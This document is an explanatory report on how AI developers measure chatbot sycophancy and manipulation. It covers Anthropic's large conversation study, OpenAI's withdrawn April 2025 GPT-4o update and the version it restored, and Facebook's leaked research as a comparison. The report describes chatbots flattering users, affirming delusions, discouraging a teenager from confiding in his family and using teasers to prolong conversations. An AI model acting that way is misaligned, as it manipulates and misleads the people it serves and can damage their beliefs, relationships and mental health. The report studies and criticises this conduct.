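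Classifier errors can also bias the comparison between groups if the new version makes people talk for longer. Phang and colleagues' experiment counted a conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any message in it. They pointed out that this produces more false alarms in long conversations and ran a further analysis to adjust for it. Without such an adjustment, a version that only made people more talkative could appear to make them more dependent.

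### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues disclosed much more about how their classifiers worked and how often they erred. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for risks to the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions, on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, letting a minor factual error pass counted as mild and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

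In its summary of the study, Anthropic reported a severe risk of false beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgments in one in 2,100 and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Mild risks of each kind occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

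About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. If many more programmers began using Claude, the overall rate would fall, even though someone asking for advice about their marriage would be no safer. An employee with the figures for each subject could see this, but a company could publish only the overall rate.

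Users gave risky conversations above-average approval across subjects, so a test scored on ratings alone would tend to favour a version that produced more of them. The people who leave ratings are not typical, however. The screening model kept the kind of conversations the researchers were looking for, which made up about 22% of a sample of rated conversations and 7% of ordinary ones. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. In those conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

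The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, different people had begun leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. An A/B test of the old and new models, scored with the same classifiers, could have helped separate these explanations.

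The researchers checked their classifiers against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 matched those ratings exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is good agreement on a matter of judgment, but 50 conversations are too few to establish how often the classifier raises a false alarm about something that occurs once in 1,300 conversations. Even if it had raised none in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The screening step may have removed many false alarms, but it also discarded about 12% of the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise estimate.

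It is also unclear how much of this is manipulation. Anthropic stressed that users often asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and that Claude obliged them. Someone who asks for a script for a difficult conversation, uses it and is glad they did has not been manipulated. But some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and told it afterwards, "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". These users come much closer to rejecting the influence once they understood it. The researchers found signs that people had acted on such advice and regretted it in 0.018% of conversations, and that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably underestimates.

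Outsiders have begun to get limited access to this kind of data. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only categories and percentages. Claude sorted the conversations by answering the researchers' questions about them. A badly worded question could produce a misleading category, and nobody would notice because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams use the same tool but reword their questions many times over several weeks, which the outside groups could not do.

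### What happens outside the chat

Logs record what a person typed and what the chatbot replied. If the woman in the earlier example stops speaking to her sister, the company will know only if she mentions it. Someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may stop using it, and in the data they will look like any other user who lost interest. The sister appears only as the user described her.

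Slow changes of opinion are even harder to detect. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about his wife every few days for a year, and each time it takes his side a little. By the end he thinks much worse of her. No single conversation would look alarming, so a classifier that judges them one at a time would probably flag nothing, and a two-week A/B test would end long before his opinion had changed much.

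Companies can follow the same person for longer. Phang and colleagues attached classifier results to internal account numbers and tracked power users for up to three months without storing what they had said. Emotional signals stayed level or declined in most users and rose in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

In a 2026 update, OpenAI said that recognising risks that only become clear over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, and that its current work on the problem covered self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Simulations can show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation, but not what a real person would do afterwards.

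A company could learn more by leaving a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for six months and asking volunteers from both groups about their relationships, beliefs and habits. The answers would still depend on what people noticed about themselves and were willing to admit. But differences that took months to develop would have time to appear, and the random assignment would let the company tell whether the new version had caused them.

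## What OpenAI staff knew about the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a developer launching a chatbot after some of its staff had doubts about how eager it was to please. OpenAI published its account on 2 May, days after withdrawing the update. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, gave a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The internal test results and messages remain private, so where the two accounts differ, outsiders can only judge which is more plausible.

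### The version that won the A/B test

Engineers built many slightly different versions of GPT-4o for the April update. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some of its users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

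Before a launch, experienced model designers also talk to the new version to judge how it feels to use, which staff call a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH. One member told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

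OpenAI gave a milder account. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The two accounts are compatible if the testers' formal feedback covered only tone and the talk of sycophancy stayed on Slack, but not if the team told the people deciding on the launch that HH was sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report when the channel opened or who read it, but an employee with access to it could have checked both.

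According to both accounts, OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because the trial users had liked HH, and has since called this the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account identifies who gave the final approval.

### Four days in April

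OpenAI began releasing HH, the GPT-4o update, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The *Model Release Notes* entry for that Friday described better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o "more proactive". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law described a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Users may have written some of these prompts to provoke a bad answer, but a safe chatbot still should not have responded that way.

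On Sunday, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Fortune reported. Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Staff from several teams met on Monday to find the cause and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, publicly acknowledged that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. In the remarks Georgetown Law quoted, neither mentioned that Jang's team had objected to HH before the launch.

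### The version that stayed for 100 days

OpenAI went back to a version that staff called GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It had released this version to paying users on 27 March and told free users to expect it over the following weeks, as Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reported. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, identified the restored version as one from November 2024. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the "previous" version, and its release notes list later updates in January and March 2025.

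Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and the last two were HH and GG. By Tuesday, then, OpenAI had made GG, one of the versions he had called sycophantic, the default again. That day, the company told users in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". This could be true, since GG may have been much less flattering than HH and still more flattering than the versions before it. But OpenAI did not tell users in either of its two statements that Altman's criticism applied to GG too. It did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

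GG remained the default until OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-5. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, dates this to 7 August, 100 days after the rollback. Between those dates, the release notes list only one change to GPT-4o, an instruction about generating images. OpenAI had admitted that its earlier notes left out too much, so it may have made other small changes, but there is no public sign that it replaced GG sooner. Most users had HH for about four days and then GG for roughly 25 times as long. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the rollback.

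Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April after weeks of conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI, which acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

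These cases do not prove that GG caused the crises. The reporters did not sort them by version, and Raine died too early for the return to GG to have played a part. Fifty cases cannot establish a rate among hundreds of millions of users. Altman later wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range is not comparable to Altman's percentage, since many people who are prone to delusions will never develop one while using a chatbot.

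### Why users caught HH and missed GG

HH's praise was absurd enough to be funny, and screenshots of it needed no explanation. The change also reached everyone within two days, so users could compare notes while they still remembered the earlier ChatGPT. GG reached free users gradually, and OpenAI had described it as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", so users who found it warmer had been told to expect an improvement.

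A few people may have noticed GG's flattery. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reported that on 25 April, Altman agreed with a user who thought the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". The word "lately" suggests that the flattery had lasted more than a day, although HH was already reaching users by then. After the return to GG, there was no outcry like the one over HH.

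GG disappeared when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and many users protested on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that some people had lost a way of working, while for others the loss felt personal. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of users begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that any model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Fondness for a chatbot isn't evidence of manipulation, and some of these users may have benefited from it. However, because users complained about losing GG, a company that relied on complaints to find out whether it was too flattering would have concluded that the problem was GPT-5.

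### What OpenAI did not measure

The Model Spec already instructed OpenAI's models not to be sycophantic, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of the model's own misbehaviour mainly to track progress, and research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own when it released HH. The Model Behavior team therefore had only its impressions to weigh against HH's measured success with users.

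Testing for sycophancy might not have been enough. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have tested for it, but he questioned what the tests would have shown. Georgetown Law pointed to a press report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier in April. More time would have helped the testers only if OpenAI had also been prepared to act on a judgment it couldn't quantify.

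In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material showing child exploitation, but the company had no search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so staff could not find out how many similar conversations there were.

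There was some evidence in the month-long experiment that OpenAI ran with MIT, which it also published in March. The participants who used ChatGPT most had fared worst on average, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea stalled for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts were reasonable, since the study could not show that heavy use caused loneliness, but they were a weaker reason to reject a reminder that users could ignore. A company does not need proof of harm to try such a small change.

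Retention was easy to measure. Turley came to OpenAI from consumer technology companies, and in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Colleagues who cared more about impressive research questioned the decision and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, daily and weekly retention had become an important measure of an update's success. HH did well on it, so the testers were objecting to a version that had achieved what the product team wanted.

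Other staff had warned about the training itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that engineers kept relying on these choices because GPT-4o was so popular. They did so even though some staff had warned earlier that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe, according to a passage that ziyunli copied into online notes. The passage does not date the warnings or explain what the staff meant by unsafe, so they may not have been thinking of flattery.

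### The argument over Replika in 2020

OpenAI employees had argued about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the company sold other developers access to its language model, including the maker of Replika, an app that lets people create a chatbot friend. Many users fell in love with their Replikas, and sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

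Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people were relying on the model for therapy, which nobody had trained it to provide. She tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Staff then debated companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked.

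OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban covered erotic messages, but a chatbot could still make a lonely person dependent on it without sexual content. Staff saw signs of attachment again in 2024, when outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice feature told it "I'll miss you" as their work ended.

Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The 2020 debate supports her on the general danger, but it took place about five years before HH and concerned a different company's app. It therefore does not prove that anyone who approved HH or restored GG expected a particular user to come to harm. Memos from 2020 could help establish whether people who had read the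 warnings were still making decisions in 2025.

### What an employee could have proved in April 2025

An employee who wanted to stop the launch or challenge the return to GG would have had good evidence for some claims and little for others.

| Claim | Evidence inside OpenAI | Strength in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | A/B test results | Provable |
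| OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | List of checks before release | Provable |
| Expert testers had doubts about HH | Test notes and Slack messages | Provable, but the wording would decide whether they had warned of sycophancy |
| HH was more sycophantic than GG | Testers' impressions | Opinion until someone tested both |
| GG was more sycophantic than earlier versions | Altman's remark on 27 April | Opinion until someone tested them |
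| HH or GG harmed users' mental health | Emails to executives, the study with MIT | Grounds for an investigation, not proof |

An employee could have tested two of these opinions fairly quickly. Georgetown Law listed two public sets of sycophancy test questions, one of them from Anthropic. Someone with access to HH, GG and the January version could have put the same questions to all three and compared the results. A large gap would have given the Model Behavior team a figure to set beside the A/B results, but a small one would have proved little, since standard tests had missed harmful behaviour in experiments with simulated users.

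The reason for HH's success with users was also a matter of opinion. HH was better at solving problems and had better memory, but it was also more flattering, and people may have come back because it was more useful. To separate these effects, staff would have needed a version with the improvements but without the flattery. They had stronger grounds for asking OpenAI to delay the launch, because they only had to show that nobody had checked for a fault the company's own rules prohibited.

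### OpenAI's reply and what it changed

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. But people who could not stop talking to it about their delusions also returned daily.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It has partly kept the last promise. Its release notes list known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but none for the changes to ChatGPT's tone in January, February and May 2026.

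OpenAI reacted more quickly in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Flattery may not trigger such flags, so the withdrawal is better evidence that OpenAI was monitoring its updates than that it could detect another version like GG.

GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared it with GPT-4o in October and found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

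In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 and credited the update with a large fall in responses that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for not detailing how it identified problematic conversations and for not committing to regular updates of its figures. OpenAI also began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, encouraging breaks during long sessions and alerting parents if a child indicated plans for self-harm. In October it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

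But commercial pressure continued. OpenAI had already made GPT-5 warmer in August after users called it cold, and said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described the safer chatbot as failing to connect with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

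In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers at the end of its answers, such as "You'll never believe…". Model Behavior had objected to a similar eagerness to prolong conversations in HH. OpenAI did not say in its notes how the teasers had got through its new checks, or whether any staff had objected to them before launch.

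## What Frances Haugen's documents proved about Facebook

The test results and messages behind the GPT-4o update are still private. Frances Haugen copied similar records while working at Facebook and released them in 2021, so her case is the best guide to what such records can prove and how a company can respond.

In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen said she joined Facebook in 2019 after someone close to her became radicalised online. She had previously worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. At Facebook she was the lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents.

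The best-known part of Haugen's disclosures was research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owns, though neither of her jobs involved that research. Staff posted their presentations on an internal message board, which is probably how Haugen could read them while working in counter-espionage. Her colleagues' slides were much harder to dismiss than her own opinion of Instagram would have been.

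### Three ways out of the company

In the spring of 2021, Haugen contacted John Tye, the founder of the legal non-profit Whistleblower Aid. *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’* (Mac and Kang, 2021) reported that she asked him for legal protection and a way to release the documents. She gave material to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles based on it in September. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency that protects investors. On 5 October, two days after revealing her identity on television, she testified to the Senate. NPR (2021) reported that the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska had also received documents.

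The SEC does not regulate what an app does to teenagers, so Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook had misled its investors. A false statement breaks securities law only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Just Security's *SEC Complaints* summarises three reasons the lawyers gave for considering harm to teenagers material. Families who learned of it might leave, which would reduce advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse to own the shares on ethical grounds, and others would fear new regulation.

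Reporting to the SEC also gave Haugen some protection, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids companies to retaliate against people who do so. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck doubted that the protection covered everything she had disclosed. The documents she gave to a newspaper are the most likely exception.

### The News Feed change of 2018

A program decides the order of posts in Facebook's News Feed, the stream that people see when they open the site. In 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the program would put less emphasis on time spent and more on "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He expected people to see more from friends and family, and cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being. Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted.

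Facebook counted an interaction whenever one user responded to another, for example by liking a friend's reshare or replying to a comment, whether the response was friendly or hostile. If a holiday photo drew ten likes and an insulting post about immigrants drew forty furious comments, the insulting post had produced more "meaningful" interactions. MSI therefore had the same weakness as a thumbs-up reward signal, since it treated a recorded reaction as a good sign.

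Some outsiders noticed the effect within months. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described an email that Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti could see the figures for his own posts, but not how Facebook ranked them against everyone else's. More than a year before Haugen came forward, the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reported that executives were blocking remedies.

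Her documents added Facebook's own analysis of the change. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, and that the change was making the News Feed "an angrier place". Another internal report, which Haugen's lawyers quoted, found that links that provoked more negative comments were likely to get more traffic. European political parties had told Facebook that the change was pushing them towards negative messages and more extreme policies. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

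Facebook's staff also projected that removing the MSI model would cut misinformation by 30% to 50%. According to the complaint, the company declined to remove it and adopted none of the research team's other proposals against viral misinformation. Yet in 2021 Facebook was still telling investors that it had introduced the model partly to "minimize the amount of divisive content that people see".

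Facebook replied that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, and that it was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it does not address the narrower charge that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that managers knew. The figure of 30% to 50% is weaker evidence, because it was a projection and left out what Facebook would have lost by making the change.

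### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported on focus groups, surveys and diary studies that Instagram had carried out since 2019. It quoted a slide headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

That figure came from a survey in six countries. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person answered six randomly chosen questions about whether they had had a particular bad experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who answered yes to at least one was then asked about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* gives the total sample as 22,410 people, but fewer than 150 teenage girls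 answered the follow-up about body image.

The table shows, for five of the problems, how the girls who reported each one answered. The percentages come from Raychoudhury (2021), *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's published reply to the Journal. She did not state the last figure for body image or suicidal thoughts, so those figures are 100% minus the other two.

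| Problem in the past month | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

A separate study combined discussions with 40 teenagers and a survey of 1,296 in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. Survey respondents saw a list of feelings, such as "Feeling like you're not attractive", and reported which they had experienced in the past month and whether any had started on Instagram. The Journal reported from this study that 13% of British and 6% of American users with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

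### How far Facebook's rebuttal holds

Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, objected that "one in three" applied only to girls who already had body image problems. If half of all girls had such problems, for example, one in six girls overall would have felt that Instagram made them worse. She was right about the figure but unfair to the Journal, whose article said the slide summarized research on girls "who experience the issues". The objection is stronger against Haugen's lawyers, who told the SEC that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened suicidal thoughts and self-injury (quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*). That matches the 13% in the table, which is a share of only the girls who had such thoughts.

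The Journal's figures of 13% and 6% had a similar fault. Facebook explained in its notes on the second study that the calculation left out everyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 of the 2,605 teenagers both had suicidal thoughts and believed they had started on the app. Facebook called this "about 1%", though it is closer to 0.6%. The sample was not representative, so this rate should not be applied to all teenagers, but 0.6% of the 22 million American teenagers who used Instagram each day would be about 130,000 people.

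Small samples make the results less precise but still informative. With 150 respondents, a figure of 32.5% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure for girls like those surveyed would probably be between 25% and 40%. Facebook also had larger studies. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and Teens* describes a 2021 survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, in which 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, though such comparisons don't necessarily cause harm.

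The discussions with 40 teenagers are much weaker evidence. Facebook had recruited people with negative experiences and, in its guide for the sessions, told staff to ask how social media might make someone's mental health worse. This undermines the slide's claim that teenagers had blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted".

Facebook's best argument was that users' own accounts cannot establish how Instagram affected them. A girl who felt worse after a bad week at school might blame the app. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told Michigan Public (2021) that large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use had mostly found little or no effect. But the same objection applies to the girls who said Instagram helped them. Raychoudhury warned that the research "did not measure causal relationships", then used it to argue that Instagram helps many struggling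 teenagers.

She also accused the Journal of quoting selectively by leaving out the favourable answers. On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls said that Instagram helped than said it hurt. The Journal's readers should have had those numbers, although the article did report that the effects were manageable for most teenagers. Facebook argued in its notes on the slides that the favourable answers "should not be ignored", but an average benefit would not excuse ignoring the group who felt worse.

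### What managers knew and outsiders did not

The documents are evidence that senior managers had reason to worry about Instagram's effect on mental health and gave the public little sign of it. They are much weaker evidence that Instagram caused mental illness, and do not prove it.

Wells and colleagues reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that staff cited it in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg. When a congressional committee asked him about children's mental health in March 2021, he answered that research showed social apps "can have positive mental-health benefits". Facebook's surveys gave him some grounds for this, but he did not mention the girls who said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. In August, two senators asked for the company's research. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its own studies and said it kept them confidential to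 encourage frank discussion among staff.

Outside experts had suspected a problem but could not check. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, attended a briefing at Facebook in January 2020 on its efforts to reduce social pressure. He later said that nobody suggested the company had internal research showing a problem. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford also wanted access to the companies' data, though his studies had found little link between social media and depression.

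Haugen's documents also described Project Daisy, a pilot that hid the number of "likes" on photos because teenagers had told Facebook that the number made them anxious. Staff found no change in overall well-being and told Zuckerberg so in 2020. Facebook still introduced the option to hide likes in May 2021. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged publicly that the feature changed little about how people felt. Outsiders learned only from the documents that executives had argued for the launch because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared.

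Some researchers struggled to get colleagues to take their findings seriously. One former researcher told the Journal, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

### Lawsuits and later whistleblowers

The SEC would not tell CBS whether it was investigating. Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower’s Claims Test SEC’s Reach* reported that a former director of the agency's San Francisco office thought it almost certainly was. In November 2021, the Ohio Attorney General's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2021) accused Facebook, by then renamed Meta, of hiding from investors what Haugen had revealed. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge, relying mainly on the claims about Instagram and children, later found that the investors had sufficiently shown Meta's statements to be false or misleading. The ruling decided whether the case could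 continue, not whether Meta had broken the law.

Two of the states that received Haugen's documents in 2021 later sued Meta. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) alleged that only Meta had the data to know how it affected young users, and that it went to great lengths to hide unfavourable findings. The State of Tennessee accused Zuckerberg of repeatedly declining employees' requests to fund measures that would have reduced the harm. Unlike a newspaper, both states could legally demand further records. Families and other plaintiffs also sued, and Lieff Cabraser's *Meta/Facebook/Instagram Snapchat YouTube TikTok Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* describes a November 2025 brief in which their lawyers alleged that Meta had played down risks to children. These are accusations by Meta's opponents in court, who choose which documents to quote, as Haugen's lawyers did.

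Arturo Béjar, another former employee, brought evidence that teenagers on Instagram were having distressing experiences. Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Details Meta's Disregard for Teen Distress* compared his account with those of earlier whistleblowers who had accused the company of misrepresenting how much harm its users experienced. AP's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) reported that he and four non-profit groups assessed Instagram's safety measures for teenagers in 2025 and called them "woefully ineffective". Outsiders can make such assessments because anyone with an account can use the safety features.

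### Whether a leak makes a company measure less

Later whistleblowers allege that Meta responded to embarrassing research by restricting it instead of improving its products. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025) reports that six of them had gone to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. They claimed that Meta had deleted or doctored research showing that children, some aged ten or younger, encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality and other products, and that managers had told researchers to stop asking questions about harm. Two whistleblowers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, told US Senator Grassley that they had faced opposition, censorship and retaliation after raising concerns about children's safety.

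Whistleblower Aid was representing the people who accused Meta of suppressing safety research, which Meta has denied. In its lawsuit, Tennessee similarly accuses Meta of limiting internal access to alarming findings. If this is true, an employee in Haugen's position might no longer find another team's slides on a message board.

Researchers may become more cautious even without an order to stop. In its notes on the leaked slides, Facebook called its staff's headlines "myopic" and suggested that one subtitle sensationalised the results. Some of the criticism was fair, but a researcher who read it would have good reason to write a vaguer headline next time, and managers who skimmed that headline might miss the problem.

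The best argument against disclosures like Haugen's is that leaks punish companies for studying harm, because companies that don't study it have no damaging studies to leak. Anthropic took a similar risk when its researchers published their estimate of how often Claude might distort users' beliefs. The argument is serious, but it would be stronger if Facebook had been acting on its research. Secrecy would have preserved the studies, but the company was already refusing to share them with senators and, by Haugen's account, to make the changes its own staff recommended.

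### How an AI developer would differ

AI developers keep records much like those Haugen copied. OpenAI tracked daily and weekly retention and used A/B tests to choose the GPT-4o version called HH, which staff had criticised as too flattering. An internal record of that decision could show, as the MSI documents did, that managers knew of a risk and preferred a version that did well on the company's measures.

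An insider could also correct a misleading percentage. Facebook had advertised that it proactively removed over 90% of the hate speech it identified, while internal records showed that it removed only 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Both figures could be true because Facebook failed to identify most hate speech. A chatbot developer could similarly claim to fix nearly all the manipulative answers its classifier flagged, and only staff would know how many the classifier missed.

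However, an employee of an AI developer would have fewer outside witnesses to support them. Publishers and political parties watched their own figures on Facebook and complained when the ranking changed. Chatbot conversations are private, and nobody outside the company has a professional reason to track large numbers of them. Meta's internal chatbot rules, which also leaked, could show what the company permitted but not how often its chatbots did it.

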